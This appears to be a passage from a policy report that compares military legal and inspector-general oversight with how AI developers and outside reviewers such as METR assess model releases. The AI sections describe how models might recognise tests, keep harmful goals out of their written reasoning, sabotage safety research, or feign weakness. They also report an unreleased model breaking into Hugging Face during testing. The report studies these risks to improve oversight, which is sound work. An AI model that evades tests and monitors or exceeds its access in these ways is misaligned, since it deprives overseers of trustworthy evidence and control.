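A judge advocate's career depends partly on the commander who receives the advice. Cohen explains in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) that a more senior lawyer rates the performance of an Army lawyer who advises on operations, while the unit's commander, as "senior rater", grades the lawyer's potential. The senior rater's grade counts most when the Army decides on promotions, and officers whose grades stay too low have to leave.

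Commanders therefore grade the lawyers who tell them whether they may strike. Cohen, an Army captain who was studying law when he wrote the article, argues that this rewards lawyers for finding a way to say yes. He draws on regulations, his own observations and the writings of other officers, and has no figures on whether lawyers who object receive lower grades. The Army could find out by comparing their grades with those of lawyers who don't object.

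Cohen proposes that only legal superiors should rate these lawyers. The Army already does something similar for military judges. Since a 2023 reform, special military prosecutors have also decided independently of commanders whether to bring charges for serious crimes such as murder and sexual assault, but he says it is too early to judge the results.

The proposal would weaken commanders' control over lawyers' careers, but lawyers would still depend on commanders for information. A commander would still decide whether to page a lawyer, and might do so less often if he had no say in that lawyer's career. The Army could reduce this risk by requiring a lawyer to be present for certain kinds of strike.

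### The removal of the top military lawyers

According to Baker and colleagues, the statutory ban on interfering with legal advice also protects the services' top lawyers, and a parallel provision covers the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before his confirmation as chairman, General Dan Caine promised the Senate that he would respect military lawyers' freedom to give their best advice without "inappropriate influence and reprisal". Earl Matthews, now the Pentagon's general counsel, also promised to respect their role.

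However, the ban applies only to officers and employees of the Defense Department, which leaves out the president.

In February 2025 Trump and Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy's top lawyer had retired weeks earlier, so all three posts were vacant. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* quotes Hegseth saying he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice" and do not try to be "roadblocks to anything". A day later he said he had meant roadblocks to the commander-in-chief's orders.

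Hegseth also planned to open up the selection of successors, because he believed military lawyers had been choosing one another. He said he would cut the posts from three stars to two, to curb the growing number of senior generals.

Some of this has a respectable case behind it. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy head of the Air Force's lawyers, wrote that an administration may choose leaders who will carry out its policies, provided the policies are legal. Complaints about overcautious lawyers also predate Trump. In 2015 David French, a former Army lawyer, argued that the rules of engagement had handed combat decisions to inexperienced lawyers. If he was right, the lawyers were raising false alarms, and a leader would have reason to make changes to reduce them.

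But in the remarks the magazine quotes, Hegseth did not identify any bad advice from Berger or Plummer. French himself later wrote that dismissing the lawyers would not change the rules and could make the advice worse. Richard Harding, a former top lawyer of the Air Force, disputed the claim about selection. He said lawyers make up less than a tenth of the boards that choose their leaders, typically with only one on each board. This also means that even the most senior lawyers owe their promotion mainly to the kind of officers they advise.

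Harding also warned that two-star lawyers would be left out of important meetings. The posts had gained their third star in 2006, after scandals over the treatment of detainees. Military lawyers had objected to some of the practices, but their advice had not reached the highest levels of government.

Berger and Plummer did not advise commanders in the field, so their removal would affect legal advice there only through the example it set. A junior lawyer who has seen the head of the profession lose his job may hesitate to object to an order. Steven Lepper, another retired Air Force lawyer, told the magazine that commanders, too, now had a reason to stop listening to legal advice. Both effects are plausible but would leave little record.

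### An early retirement and 600 lawyers on loan

In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the chairman's senior legal counsel, announced that he was retiring nearly a year before the end of his term. The Pentagon had said it consulted the holder of this post about the boat strikes. In *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, Rutledge (2026) quotes Widmar as saying that the job had forced him to live apart from his wife for two years and that he wanted to put his family first.

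Nothing public contradicts that explanation, and it would be unfair to count Widmar as a lawyer whom the administration pushed out. His departure followed several others, including the early retirement of the admiral in charge of Southern Command, which oversees the boat strikes. The pattern makes people suspicious, but it can't show why he left.

Leaders can also weaken legal review without removing any lawyers, by giving them other work. In 2025 the Justice Department used roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and special assistant US attorneys, according to *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026). The administration wanted help with a real problem, a large backlog of immigration cases.

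Baker and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 military lawyers are on active duty. If all 600 came from that group, the loan would have taken about one in eight, though some may have been reservists. The loan's effect on military operations depends on which jobs they left. Losing a lawyer who writes wills at a base office would not affect targeting, but losing one from a strike cell might leave a night shift without legal advice. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a law requiring an investigation into how the government used these lawyers.

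### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Inspectors general ought to be harder to capture than judge advocates. They have a right of access and stay outside the chain of command. Under a 2022 amendment, the president also has to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one.

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email with immediate effect, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The emails cited "changing priorities". Trump told reporters that such dismissals were common, and that some people thought certain inspectors general had been unfair or had not been doing their jobs. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited in 1981 and later rehired some, but that was long before the notice requirement existed.

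Eight of those dismissed sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Trump had broken the law by dismissing them without giving the notice or the reasons. But she declined to reinstate them, because he could have sent Congress the notice and dismissed them again 30 days later.

The plaintiffs won the legal argument but still lost their jobs. Even if a president obeys the rule, 30 days is short compared with the work it is meant to protect. The Pentagon inspector general's evaluation of the boat strikes, for example, has already taken nearly seven months.

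The Pentagon office continued to scrutinise the department after losing its leader. In May 2026 it criticised the handling of the civilian-harm programme and began examining the boat strikes. An office with hundreds of career staff and a legal duty to report can keep working after its leader is removed, whereas a single embedded lawyer's review ends when that lawyer is removed. But the office left the legality of the strikes out of its evaluation, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have done so under Storch.

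### Can any reviewer withstand hostile leaders?

No reviewer inside an organisation seems able to withstand leaders who are determined to end review and willing to accept the political damage. Two laws supported the work of the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, and commanders argued for keeping many of them, but most lost their posts. The inspectors general also lost their jobs, although they had the strongest formal protection of anyone discussed here.

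Protections can still make capture harder and slower. Dividing control over the reviewer helps most, because a hostile leader then has to win over or defeat more people. In Gujarat, the auditor's income no longer depended on the plant being audited. A nuclear plant's owner who wanted an inspector moved would have to persuade the regulator. When one person can appoint, pay, assess and remove a reviewer, the reviewer has nobody else to turn to for support.

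Long, staggered terms can slow a takeover. Suppose five reviewers serve ten-year terms and one seat falls vacant every two years. A leader with a four-year term would normally fill two seats, which is not a majority. This works only if the law forbids early dismissal and a court will enforce the ban by reinstating dismissed reviewers. The inspectors general had neither protection.

Rules about dismissal also don't prevent a slow loss of money and staff, like the one the civilian-harm programme suffered. Legislators who want a review office to survive would have to guarantee it a minimum number of staff and a separate budget, as well as protect its head from dismissal.

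Making it too hard to remove reviewers also has risks. Some reviewers are lazy or wrong, and others object to so much that sound decisions suffer. If nobody can dismiss a reviewer who raises constant false alarms, the organisation will probably look for ways to avoid consulting that reviewer. Requiring leaders to publish their reasons for a dismissal is a reasonable compromise, since a leader with good reasons can give them.

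The reviewers who are hardest to remove usually have the least access to information. The Pentagon could not dismiss the reporters who disproved its account of the Kabul strike, but those reporters had to work without its drone video or intelligence files. The GAO comes closer to combining independence with access. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term and can be removed early only by Congress. The GAO also has a statutory right to federal agencies' records, although agencies sometimes resist. Warren's proposal would have the Comptroller General investigate the 600 lawyers. But the GAO can only make recommendations, and the Pentagon has rejected its advice before.

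## How are decisions to release AI models reviewed now?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives decide whether to release a model, mostly on the advice of people who work for them. Private outside reviewers gained much more access in 2026, but they have to negotiate that access with the developer and can't stop a release.

A developer usually makes two deployment decisions about a major model. The first lets staff use it inside the company, where it may write code or run experiments, and the second releases it to the public. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that some of the worst harm could come earlier, during internal use, for example if a model tampered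 with its successor. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it now does the embedded work it recommends, but a test of the finished model still can't prevent harm that happened months before.

### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and it publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets out how the company prepares and approves the risk reports.

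Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

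Once the report is approved, Anthropic sends it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that was set up to hold the company to its public mission and can elect some of the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve a report themselves only if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In such an argument, Anthropic claims that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role.

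The Trust has more power over outside review. According to Anthropic (2026), since 29 April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a public or private external review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The Trust can insist on a review, but its request doesn't oblige the company to hold a release.

Without such a request, Anthropic has to obtain an external review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, based on what it expects of future models. Redactions are significant if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust determines that they keep readers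 from meaningfully judging the company's conclusions.

The timing makes this closer to after-the-fact review. Suppose the two executives approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the Trust that day. The outside reviewer must receive it by 8 March, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt, which could be as late as 7 April. The procedure doesn't require Anthropic to delay a release until the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

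The terms for reviewers are otherwise fairly strong. Reviewers see the whole report, except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, though several reviewers may divide the sections between them. They can't hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and they shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They may publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct during the review if they don't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic proposes the reviewers, whereas the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random.

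Anthropic also doesn't publish a risk report with every release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the rules on external review don't cover this analysis. For a model in internal use, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research.

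About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. The check does not assess whether its decisions were right. Employees can report violations anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Anthropic can change all these rules itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company issued five versions of the rules between February and July 2026. One amendment gave the Trust its powers over external review. Another required the company to give the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

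### OpenAI

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests to see whether a model might have reached a new level of danger, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. These tests can rule out a danger but can't confirm it, so the company may also use human red teams, expert advice or outside evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

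Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations. In the Three Lines Model, the group would belong to the second line.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's decisions to release models. It can hold a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit. On paper, this power is stronger than the usual role of Anthropic's Trust, which can block a decision only in the marginal-risk case.

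In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and it had apparently not published a replacement by early December. One reason for the rewrite was Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which requires safeguards during development as well as at release. The other was that an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its new safety measures were simply a reaction to that incident.

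*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold. The company also made closer monitoring mandatory for training its most capable models. The monitoring software is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given any model.

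It is less clear who now does the internal testing. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

For models still in training or internal use, OpenAI wants to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But the company described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on the rules. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", mainly where a model might evade human oversight.

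### Google DeepMind

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff test models against "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. If a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case, and a governance body inside Google has to find it adequate before public release. This version extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

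Under the framework, internal reviewers can hold a release, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. Outside testers contribute evidence, but the framework does not give outsiders a vote on the safety case. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google gave early access to the British government's AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from Apollo and other specialist firms.

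### METR's pilot with four developers

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's terms.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote a public report on all four.

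The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

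Any company could also leave the pilot privately until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR says that its dependence on good relations with developers affected the pilot's design and its judgement about which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It stands by its conclusions, but wants future assessments to have clearer rules about disclosure.

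METR did not get these better terms in all its work. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chains of thought. However, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). Readers comparing METR's two reports therefore have to check which one the developer could have blocked.

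A METR researcher also spent several weeks on site at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). An Anthropic employee had proposed the work, which was separate from the pilot.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a non-profit research lab) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

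Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff will work on site at OpenAI, much like resident reviewers, and examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and to selected tests, training records and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, whereas a resident inspector at a nuclear plant doesn't need the owner's permission in this way.

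Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. OpenAI's board committee will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

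Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip and also limits Apollo's use of the conversations that make working on site valuable.

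METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. They are right about access, because Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. That access is still considerably better than a test of the finished model just before launch.

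### Government testers

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither depends on developers for funding, but the British institute has no legal right to see a model, so a developer could stop cooperating with it.

The institutes can also publish some of their methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four models, including some of Anthropic's. In the tests, each model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it has opportunities to sabotage safety research.

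The table compares the main reviewers at each company. Outside reviewers' terms vary by agreement, so their entries describe particular arrangements.

| Company and reviewer | Reporting line | Timing | Access | Power to hold | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Company employee | Before approval of a risk report or deployment | Internal evidence | Yes, through the approval decision | Company decides |
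| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside management | Usually after executives approve a risk report | Risk reports, staff feedback and briefings | Only where marginal risk is a major part of the case | Can request a public review |
| Anthropic: external reviewer of a risk report | Own organisation; the Trust approves the choice | Usually after executives approve the report | Almost the whole report | None | Yes, except confidential information |
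| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Before deployment | Internal evidence | None; leadership can reject its advice | Company decides |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Around major releases | Includes embedded assessors' unredacted findings | Can delay a release | Company decides |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Own organisation; OpenAI approves staff | Six weeks, not tied to a release | Selected models and records | None | Released models only, subject to redaction |
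| Google DeepMind: internal governance body | Google | Before release of a model that reaches a critical level | Safety case | Yes | Company decides |
| Google: METR in the 2026 pilot | Own organisation | During internal use | Top internal models and non-public information | None | Yes, subject to redaction |

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside review. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

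Signatories to the Code agree to test their most capable models and to have independent outsiders evaluate them too. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, but they don't need the office's approval before release. OpenAI's governance framework, which is also its public summary for the Code, provides only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts. This leaves OpenAI more discretion than the Code does.

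California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

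New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state requires an outside body to approve a release.

The federal government has no licensing law either, but it has held up releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. This would be review by an outside body before the release decision, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most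 advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling commitments under a "White House Accord". In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The public therefore can't tell what federal reviewers look for, or what would lead them to object to a model.

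## What have inside and outside reviewers of AI models caught and missed?

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the danger from its own models, along with two critiques of the report, one by Anthropic employees and one by METR. This is the closest thing so far to a side-by-side test of inside and outside review of AI models.

Much of the other public evidence also comes from Anthropic, which reveals more about its reviews than most developers do. A company that publishes no reviews has no visible misses, so the errors described below don't suggest that Anthropic makes more errors than its competitors. These cases can show that reviewers sometimes overlook a certain kind of fault and who noticed it first, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find.

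### The 2025 pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice exercise. Anthropic's policy would require a full written argument about misbehaving models once its models crossed a threshold that none had yet reached, and the company wanted to try writing one and having it reviewed. The report covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It focuses on Claude Opus 4 and describes the risk as "very low, but not completely negligible". The model had been public since May, so neither review could have affected the decision to release it.

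The inside reviewers were Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger, who leads the team, linked its work to the internal reviews that company policy requires. The team had all the information the report's writers had. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by the report's lead author, the team checked the report's facts and redid a lot of its analysis.

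METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and spent about ten weeks on it. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, sample data from earlier tests and some internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, then asked for more detail on five subjects.

Both teams accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk, but they doubted parts of the argument and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. The internal reviewers also disagreed with some of the report's framing. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the two reviews but did not endorse every concern, and they published without waiting to settle the remaining disputes.

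METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades its objections by importance. METR found no "critical" issues, which would probably change the main conclusion of Anthropic's report, but it listed three "significant" issues and nine minor ones. The table gives the three significant issues and three of the minor ones.

| What Anthropic argued | What METR objected | Grade |
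|---|---|---|
| On complex tasks, Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning | Harmful goals might never appear in its written reasoning at all | Significant |
| Tests of the model's behaviour would probably have revealed dangerous goals | The model may recognise a test more easily than Anthropic assumed | Significant |
| Some kinds of sabotage would be too complex for the model | Anthropic did not explain how it had judged their complexity | Significant |
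| Auditors found faults that colleagues had planted in practice models | The planted faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them says little about subtle ones | Minor |
| Opus 4 often fails at tasks that take more than tens of minutes | A far more expensive set-up might complete hour-long software tasks reliably | Minor |
| A model would rarely gain from pretending to be weak | It might gain by misleading researchers about longer-term trends | Minor |

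METR's objection about planted faults applies to the exercise by Marks and colleagues described earlier, which Anthropic cited as evidence. If METR is right, the exercise's result holds only for faults about as hard to find as the planted ones.

### What only METR's questions brought out

METR's checklist included how Anthropic had trained the model's chain of thought. The company's case relied partly on reading that text for signs of bad intentions. If training had penalised the model for writing down harmful thoughts, finding none in the text would be weaker evidence that it had none.

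Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised several sections of the report. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged "internal miscommunications" on the subject that came to light only because of METR's questions. The company had moved away from this kind of training in two newer models, and it said that working with METR had sped up some of its changes.

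Anthropic's own reviewers had at least as much access as METR did, and the company had also opened the unredacted report to its technical employees. METR seems to have found the mistake because it asked a specific question that the insiders thought they could already answer. It had used a similar checklist to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5, so it brought questions from its work on another company's model. But METR was also an additional reviewer, and an Anthropic employee who worked through the same checklist might have found the same mistake. A single case can't separate the effect of METR's independence from the effect of an extra review.

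METR could do less to verify the answers it received. It wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's replies. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into training Opus 4 than earlier models.

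The two reviews were not independent of each other either, because METR saw a draft of the internal one early in its work, so any overlap between their findings is hard to interpret. When two reviewers work separately, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed, by the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. If the insiders find *a* faults, the outsiders find *b*, and *c* are on both lists, then the outsiders have caught *c*/*a* of the faults the insiders found. If they catch the same share of all faults, the total is *a* × *b* / *c*.

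In an invented example, insiders find 12 faults, outsiders find nine, and six of the faults are found by both. The estimated total is then 18, of which the two teams have found 15 and missed three. But if the outsiders had picked up two of the six shared faults from the insiders' draft, they would have found only seven themselves, four of them shared. The estimated total would then rise to 21, with six missed, so reading the draft would have halved the estimate of missed faults. That estimate could also be too high, if METR left out points that the insiders had already covered.

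Counting only the published objections also underestimates what reviewers found, because review is supposed to get problems fixed, and some are fixed before publication. An earlier version of METR's review contained six significant issues and 17 minor ones. By the final version, Anthropic had dealt with many of them, and METR had added some new ones.

### Two reports on Claude Opus 4.6

METR handled this better in its next review. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and planned to publish a sabotage report on it shortly afterwards. METR reviewed the report's 11 February version and then a revised version of 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March and advised readers to use the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. Readers can therefore see METR's objections as they stood before Anthropic responded.

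METR again had a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR (2026). METR also read five passages that the public version leaves out.

METR's main objection was to the alignment assessment, which tests whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. As in the pilot, METR thought the model might recognise the tests, which would weaken the results. This time it also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and it inferred that there might be more. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

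METR wrote that it was confident partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The executives who approved the release could not have had that evidence.

METR was much more critical of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic had surveyed employees about how they used the model and cited the results as evidence that the risk was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get, as METR's earlier research had shown. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

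Someone without specialist knowledge could find this last mistake by comparing the summary with the responses. Anthropic had apparently not corrected it in its own review before publication.

METR concluded that the evidence in the section was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It still accepted that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. A reviewer who checked only Anthropic's conclusion would have missed this weakness in the evidence.

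METR's original review describes the report as it stood on 27 April, at least 11 weeks after the release of Opus 4.6. By then the review no longer covered Anthropic's most capable model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounts for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, notes that neither it nor the section applies to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

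METR's most important objection to the section turned out to be that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could take over research completely, when AI might greatly accelerate research well before that.

### How fast is research accelerating?

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page report describes the situation as of 15 July. In its section on limitations, Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR had raised this point in both earlier sabotage reviews, but Anthropic's staff were also studying it, so METR's influence is hard to judge. The report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude may find errors that people miss, but it is a poor choice for checking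 whether models like itself can be trusted.

The report's public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The policy's threshold for automating AI research also uses a factor of 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's models cross the threshold when two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

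The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave Anthropic's central estimate as just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

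The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories also reported a great many readings just inside the limit, but one estimate is far too little to show a similar pattern at Anthropic. Anthropic also gave METR the figures that made the criticism possible.

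In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review 12 weeks after the report and 16 weeks after the date the report describes, which is a long delay given the pace of progress METR was measuring.

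METR's access varied widely even within this one report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, METR's reviewers saw only the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight.

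METR investigated much more deeply for the research section. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews, compared with one for the pilot, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

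METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Progress on that index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

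Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

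METR's case that AI progress had accelerated would have been weaker without access to Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument untenable. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the reviewers had been wrong too, and they changed their minds because of what they saw inside the company.

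### What METR could not publish

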